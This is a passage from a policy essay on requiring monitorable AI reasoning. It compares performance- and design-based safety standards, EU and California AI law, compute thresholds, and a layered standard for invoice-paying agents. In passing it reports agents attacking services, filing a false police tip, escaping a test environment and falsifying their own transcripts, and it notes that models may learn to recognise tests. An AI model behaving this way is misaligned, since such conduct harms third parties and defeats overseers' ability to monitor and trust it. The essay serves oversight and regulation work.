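Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, and argued that political will would not be enough: "we need thoughtful technical specifications."

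OpenAI promises in the system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment extends to new situations. The promise allows for methods other than reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring a network's internal activity, so it could apply to any architecture. But OpenAI doesn't say what the limit is or which test would measure it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept the promise.

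On 10 September, Redwood Research published a proposal for what companies should disclose. It would not prohibit any design. Instead, it asks companies for three things:

| What companies would publish | Details |
|---|---|
| Facts about architecture | Opaque serial depth, verified by outsiders, and whether agents exchange or store information that people can't read |
| Evidence about monitorability | Test results for different architectures and training methods, which outside experts could check and add to |
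| A policy on risky architectures | Which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability |

The proposal covers both products and unreleased prototypes if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research wants outsiders to see the evidence early because a company can abandon a design more easily while it is still experimental. Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, for example every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased depth. Employees would also have a way to report false statements to the reviewers.

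Redwood Research suggests a second measure that doesn't require analysing a network's layout. Companies would compare a new method's gain in performance without a chain of thought with its gain in overall performance. Suppose that, in the past, a 10-point gain in overall performance usually came with a 6-point gain without a chain of thought. If a new design raises overall performance by 10 points but performance without a chain of thought by 15, it has improved unwritten reasoning disproportionately. This comparison would help to separate the effect of an unusual architecture from ordinary progress, which the Astra results could not do.

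The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Redwood Research acknowledges. Agents could share internal data in worrying ways that add little depth. Companies that took part would have to reveal some of their intellectual property, and any company could decline. Each company would also decide how much monitorability to give up for better performance, although the public could see that decision.

OpenAI's November study examines how architecture and training affect monitorability, so it provides some of the evidence that Redwood Research asked for. In December, draganover called on all leading developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI had done.

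Others have argued for a rule about results. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not make systems harder to scrutinise. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that in AISI's tests, some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

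Facts about Astra's design remained scarce. Three days after AISI's report and three months after The Information's, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

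## How safety standards and AI laws state their requirements

Regulators in other industries have argued for decades about whether to prescribe results or designs. A building code could require a balcony to carry 300 kilograms per square metre or to have steel beams of a certain thickness. The weight rule is a performance-based standard, which sets the required result and leaves the means open. The beam rule is a design-based standard, which prescribes the means.

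Few rules are purely one type or the other. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) treats the two types as "end points along a spectrum". A UK government review also finds that regulators usually mix them, for example by setting a goal and adding a "safe harbour", a ready-made method that they will accept as compliant.

Performance-based standards let companies adopt a better method as soon as somebody invents it, and they can still apply after the technology changes. Design-based standards are easier to check, because an inspector can measure a beam in a minute but can't load every balcony to its limit. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, favours well-made performance standards, but acknowledges in its guidance for regulators (Mercatus Center) that a company following a prescribed design can be more confident that it complies.

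### Two failures of rules about results

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* says the aim was to help the economy by allowing more innovation and efficiency in construction. Walls had to keep water out, and most structural parts had to last at least 50 years, but builders could choose how. Many fixed a smooth, plaster-like cladding straight onto a timber frame, with no gap for water to drain. When the surface cracked, water got in and the frames rotted.

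Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the resulting liability came to NZ$11.3 billion. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* concludes that the system "demonstrably failed". New Zealand replaced it in 2004 with a more conservative system that was still performance-based.

A writer in the trade magazine Building Today argues that the original code was sound and that not one leaky building complied with it. The code came with "acceptable solutions", designs that automatically counted as compliant. For outside walls, these gave only nominal coverage of three types of cladding, and architects were supposed to work out everything else from the code's general statements. The argument is plausible, but compliance was still hard to check. An inspector can't tell by looking at a new house whether its frame will last 50 years, so somebody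 has to judge the design, and the code gave inspectors little to judge it by.

In the Volkswagen scandal, regulators could directly measure the result they regulated. US rules limited how many grams of nitrogen oxides a car could emit per mile, and the official test ran the car on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds. About 11 million Volkswagen cars worldwide had software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

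Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations* points to a similar, earlier scandal over heavy truck engines in the 1990s. Seven manufacturers settled with the US government in 1998 over about 1.3 million engines that passed the laboratory test but emitted much more on motorways.

In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese concludes that such regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". US law already restricted design by banning "defeat devices" that weaken emission controls in normal driving. The ban let prosecutors bring a case once they knew about Volkswagen's software, but it didn't help anyone find it. Better measurement helped reveal it, and since 2017 the EU has tested new types of car on the road as well as in the laboratory.

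This problem is harder for AI developers because a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Banning deliberate cheating, such as the kind Volkswagen's engineers programmed, would therefore not be enough.

### Two failures of rules about designs

Rules about designs have also failed, usually because they stayed in force after the technology changed. From 1940 until 1983, US rules allowed only sealed-beam headlamps in a few standard sizes on cars. Later, manufacturers developed adaptive headlamps, which keep the main beam on but dim the part that would dazzle another driver. The US standard covered only separate high and low beams, so adaptive headlamps did not comply, although drivers in Europe could already buy them. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013, but the US road safety agency did not allow adaptive headlamps until 2022.

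Passwords are an example closer to software. In 2003, the US standards agency NIST published guidance that led many organisations to require mixed character types and regular password changes. People responded with predictable choices, such as adding an exclamation mark or raising the last digit by one. NIST reversed this advice in 2017, but by then companies had copied the old advice into many internal rules and contracts.

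The harm done by rules that prescribe a design is easy to overlook. New Zealand could count its rotten houses, but nobody can say exactly which night-time collisions adaptive headlamps would have prevented, so comparing only the famous scandals makes performance-based standards look worse than they are. Still, prescribing a design can work well when engineers know which failures it prevents, as with memory-safe programming languages.

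### A requirement for a type of product and a claim about one product

Governments that buy security products use the Common Criteria, published as the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. Under this standard, a Protection Profile states the security needs for a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards, independently of how the product is implemented. The supplier of a specific product writes a Security Target, which depends on that product's implementation and in which the supplier can claim conformance to a Protection Profile. A laboratory then evaluates the product against its Security Target.

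Both documents describe the threats, the organisation's policies and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. They then set objectives for the product and its surroundings, and translate the product's objectives into detailed security requirements. Only the Security Target explains how the particular product meets those requirements.

This structure is close to Zave and Jackson's. The objectives for the product's surroundings are mostly domain assumptions (K), and the requirements on the product are mostly specification (S). A buyer can use one profile to compare two firewalls that work quite differently, and an evaluator still has a document that describes the actual product.

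A neutral profile can still rest on unrealistic assumptions. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, the fourth of seven levels of evaluation effort. The profile it met assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but that assumption did not hold for computers connected to the internet, and in 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 computers around the world.

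A profile also applies to only one type of product, and somebody has to decide what belongs to that type. A profile for "AI agents that make payments" could cover all three designs of the office agent, while one for "programs that check payments" would cover only one.

### Integrity levels and the methods behind them

Standards for industrial safety equipment combine results and designs in a different way. IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that protect people from physical harm, such as one that shuts down an overheating reactor. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), defined by how likely a safety function is to fail dangerously. The table gives the levels for a function that acts only occasionally, and adds the number of failure-free trials that the rule of three would require to rule out a worse failure rate with 95% confidence:

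| Level | Permitted chance of failure on each demand | Trials without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The levels are defined without reference to hardware or software, so they could apply to a valve or a neural network. But for software, the standard recommends development methods for each level instead of relying mainly on tests to show that the software reaches it. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" method has to justify the omission to an assessor.

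Many of these methods suit conventional code. At the higher levels, they include restricted programming languages, a modular structure and tests that execute every statement in the program. A neural network can pass such tests trivially, because a single input may run nearly all of its code, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that these tests don't check. The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice is not a general ban on neural networks, but the edition gave little help to engineers who wanted to use them.

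The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, tries to close the gap. It classifies an AI component in two ways. One classification concerns the technology:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under the existing safety standards.
- Class II: they can't do so fully, but they can identify further methods that would give enough assurance.
- Class III: they know of no adequate set of methods.

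The other classification is based on how the component is used, which ranges from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on safety because engineers have separated it from the safety function. If a company applied the same scheme to payments, the model in the checker design would fall near the harmless end, while the same model with direct access to the bank would be at the other end.

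ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts existing road-vehicle standards to machine learning. It requires engineers to specify data and analyse it for safety, much as they would a physical part, and it requires an argument that the evidence supports the safety claims. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 project is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements.

These documents suggest that an architecture-neutral target stays usable longer than the methods for reaching it. Engineers could keep the four integrity levels when neural networks arrived, but they had to write new rules for what counts as evidence. For Class III technology, they have a target but no recognised way to show they have met it.

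### What AI laws require in December 2026

Recent AI laws have the same division between general targets and missing detail:

| Rule | Neutral wording | Reference to design | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, definition of an AI system | A "machine-based system" with some autonomy | It "infers" how to generate its outputs | The European Commission, through guidelines, and the courts |
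| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Special duties for systems that keep learning | European standards bodies |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | A number of operations, whatever the network | Counts training, not use | The Commission, which can change the number |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Levels of risk and capability | Reports on architecture and the chain of thought | Developers, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
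| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and financial damage | Applies above a number of training operations | Large developers |

The Act's definition of an AI system, which Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity* reproduces, mentions no type of network, but the word "infers" excludes some software. An introductory clause states that the definition should not cover programs that only follow rules people wrote. The Act therefore counts a trained model that chooses which invoices to pay as an AI system, but not a handwritten program that behaves identically. This distinction is defensible because engineers have better grounds for predicting what the handwritten program will do with new invoices.

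Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup plans. Redundancy is therefore permitted but not required, which matters because a backup can share the original's fault, as it did on Ariane 5. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs and distort later behaviour. That duty is architecture-relative because it has no meaning for a system that never changes.

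The Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Harmonised standards, which the EU commissions from European standards bodies, are supposed to specify this, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

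By October 2026, the EU had published one harmonised standard for AI. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). It concerns how a company organises its work, so it can apply to any architecture, but it doesn't specify how robust a hiring model must be. The Mercatus Center places such management-based regulation outside the spectrum between performance and design standards.

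Who writes the missing standards is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. What "appropriate" means may depend more on the committees writing the standards than on the legislators who chose the word.

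### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The EU has not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can use to show they meet their obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. It covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is the risk of people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a description that could apply to a model of any design.

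Developers who sign the code must define levels of risk "in terms of model capabilities" and explain which safeguards each level would require. They choose the levels themselves, but the levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The chapter also defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which avoids the difficult question of what a model believes.

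Its security rules resemble Common Criteria. An appendix pairs each objective with a recommended measure. For example, the developer should run a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to reduce the risk that the model will copy itself out of the company's computers. A developer who departs from a listed measure must use another that achieves the same objective, and justify the choice. The objective can therefore stay the same even if a better measure replaces sandboxes.

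Architecture appears mainly in what developers have to report:

| Occasion | What the developer provides to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Before release | "a high-level description of the model's architecture", and how it differs from the company's other models |
| When the risks change | For example, a summary of new architectures that greatly improve capability, or notice that a chain of thought has become "less legible by humans" |
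| On request | A detailed description of the architecture, and of how the model fits into larger systems |

Constantin notes that the code turns the monitorability reporting that Korbak and colleagues had only asked for into a filing with a named authority. A developer who signed the code and released a model like Astra would have to consider making such a filing. But the public might not see it, because the code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

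The chapter sets no minimum for monitorability. It requires that outside evaluators have access to chains of thought "if available", but not that a chain of thought exist or be informative. The code does cover increases in a looped model's depth after release, because developers must update their report if capabilities change materially, for instance through the use of more computation. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new risk assessment before releasing it.

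The code applies to models, not complete systems, but it requires developers to test a model with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use, because the surrounding software affects the risk. Gringras measured differences between scaffolds that show why this testing is necessary. However, customers may still connect the model to software the developer has never seen.

Much of the code depends on judgement, and other organisations have begun to supply guidance. The code requires developers to state how a model should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests comparing that statement with the company's advertising and evaluations to check whether it omits any intended behaviour that affects the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on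 who in a company must manage risk and adds a checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries. Enforcement may settle other questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### California's approach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, who must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

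The law defines catastrophic risk mainly by results. The definition covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including those in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

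None of this refers to a network's layout, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep a model monitorable. It lets them choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might make those choices. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU's chapter and secondarily on SB 53, so a company that followed it would be using details from the EU's chapter to comply with SB 53.

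The weakness of this approach is that a company can write a framework that is vague or promises little, and then follow it perfectly. Publication does give outsiders a chance to object.

### Is training compute a neutral proxy?

Both laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models deserve the most attention. Under the EU's threshold, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros.

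The training-compute threshold has advantages as a legal trigger because it doesn't mention transformers and a developer can calculate whether a model meets it without running safety tests. According to Pinsent Masons, developers are expected under the Act to know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

However, the same amount of computation can produce very different models. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

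training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

which is a third of the EU's threshold. A dense network with the same total number of parameters and the same data would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold. The dense network might have been more capable, so the difference is not simply an error. But the purpose of a mixture of experts is to get more capability from each operation, and developers who succeed at this can stay below the line with a more capable model than the line's authors had in mind.

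Looped transformers also pose a problem for thresholds based on training compute. Loops run during training count toward the threshold, but extra loops run when the model is in use do not, and neither does a longer chain of thought. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable after training without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

Better methods also weaken the threshold over time. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. If that rate had continued for the 29 months from the Act's publication in July 2024 to December 2026, the computation needed would have halved about 3.6 times. A model trained with roughly 8 × 10²³ operations would then perform as well as one that had needed 10²⁵ in July 2024.

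The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or consider other thresholds based partly on capability.

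The law partly protects against both errors. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer of a model above the threshold can argue, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

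A training-compute threshold is neutrally worded, but it favours designs that do more with less training. Regulators can reasonably use it to decide which developers to question first, provided they update the number. It would be a poor safety requirement, because a model trained with little compute can still be unsafe.

### Should the law require monitorable models?

Neither the Act, the code nor SB 53 requires developers to keep models above a set level of monitorability. Winter and co-author Cullen O'Keefe argue that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny, and they begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. If people can't reconstruct what an agent did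 and why, they will struggle to hold anyone responsible.

Competition strengthens the case for a legal duty. A developer may want to keep a model's reasoning readable but fear that rivals will adopt a cheaper design that hides it. A law that binds all developers could remove that pressure, which one company's promise doesn't do. The trend also makes delay riskier. Taylor and colleagues describe oversight as critical because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. One of the recent incidents occurred during AISI's own testing.

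One objection is that nobody knows how to measure what the law would require. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. A pass mark on OpenAI's monitorability tests, for example, would give developers a reason to train models to explain themselves clearly in similar tests. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, as with Volkswagen's cars and emissions tests.

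A legal duty to produce a readable chain of thought could also protect the wrong thing, because it might exclude a future model that doesn't write out its reasoning but whose internal activity people can interpret reliably. Such a rule could become outdated, as the rule on sealed-beam headlamps did. Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring the chain of thought as imperfect and recommend it alongside other safety methods.

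The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But that system wasn't running and nobody was monitoring the model, so a law that required only that models be monitorable would not have helped. The law would also have to cover how the company uses the model.

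Written reasoning was also incomplete evidence after the event. Henry reports that investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Henry favours also reading a model's internal activity, which would be harder for the model to falsify in the same way. But Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods. The definition in AISI's primer includes any "other available evidence", so it could include such techniques if they improve.

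A duty could take several forms:

| What the law would require | What an inspector would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report any loss of monitorability | Test results from old and new models | Permits any loss that the developer reports |
| Accept no loss without new evidence of safety | The same results, and a way to judge the new evidence | Protects little if the older model was already hard to monitor |
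| Reach a minimum score | An agreed test and pass mark | Developers may train for the test |
| Avoid certain designs | Access to the architecture | Forbids designs that people may learn to monitor |

A minimum score would be premature with today's tests, and a ban on designs would rest on weak evidence about which designs cause the damage. A duty to report is much easier to justify, and the EU's code already contains part of it. The rule against loss without new evidence goes further and resembles OpenAI's promise after Astra. It improves on that promise because someone other than the developer would decide whether the new evidence was good enough. It also would not need a perfect score, because it compares two models under the same tests.

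### A two-layer standard for the office agent

The office agent shows how a standard could combine a neutral requirement with evidence suited to each design. Suppose a trade association wants one standard for all agents that pay invoices. The upper layer, like a Protection Profile, would apply to every product:

1. No payment above 1,000 euros leaves the company's account unless the finance director has approved its payee and sum. Everything owed on one invoice counts as a single payment.
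2. Unapproved payments can't exceed 20,000 euros a day, even if the agent fails completely.
3. An auditor can find out within five working days what led to any given payment.
4. The supplier shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent would pay fewer than 1 in 10,000 unapproved invoices of this size in the conditions the supplier describes, and has somebody independent try to defeat it.
5. The supplier lists every assumption about the agent's surroundings, and the company names a person responsible for keeping each one true.

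If 5,000 large unapproved invoices arrive in a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one unauthorised payment every two years on average. With the daily limit, the expected loss from ordinary errors is at most 10,000 euros a year. This calculation doesn't cover a fraudster who finds a wording that works and uses it every day. The daily limit caps each day's loss, but the losses add up until somebody notices, so the company would also need to compare payments with approvals frequently.

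The lower layer would specify what counts as evidence for each design:

| Subject | Direct access | Checker | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 30,000 failure-free trials with independently written invoices, and approvals that the model's mail software can authenticate | Inspection or proof of the checking program, and a search for other routes to the bank | 30,000 failure-free trials with all the agents running together |
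| Daily limit | The bank enforces it | The bank or the checker enforces it | The bank enforces it |
| Finding the cause of a payment | Tests with planted causes, and notice of any loss of monitorability | The record of approvals, plus the same tests if the auditor needs to know why the model proposed the payment | A log of messages between agents, and tests with planted causes |
| New evidence needed after | Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools | Any change to the checker or to access to the bank | Any change to an agent or to how the agents communicate |

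The team of agents needs to be tested as a whole because agents that look reliable individually can fail together. The checker doesn't need 30,000 trials if an engineer can show from its code that it never releases an unapproved payment. Both kinds of evidence support the same requirement, but neither would work well for the other design.

A supplier may eventually offer a design with no column in this table. New Zealand's code left architects to work out such cases for themselves. A safer rule would let the supplier propose a new column, as the EU's code allows alternative security measures, but would require approval from an assessor the supplier did not choose. Until the column was approved, the agent could suggest payments but not make them.

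The standard does not forbid direct access, but it makes the risks of direct access time-consuming to rule out. If a tester takes ten minutes to write a realistic forged invoice, writing 30,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and the supplier might have to repeat many of the trials after each update. Inspecting a short checking program could take a few days. Most suppliers would probably build the checker, although the upper layer does not mention one.
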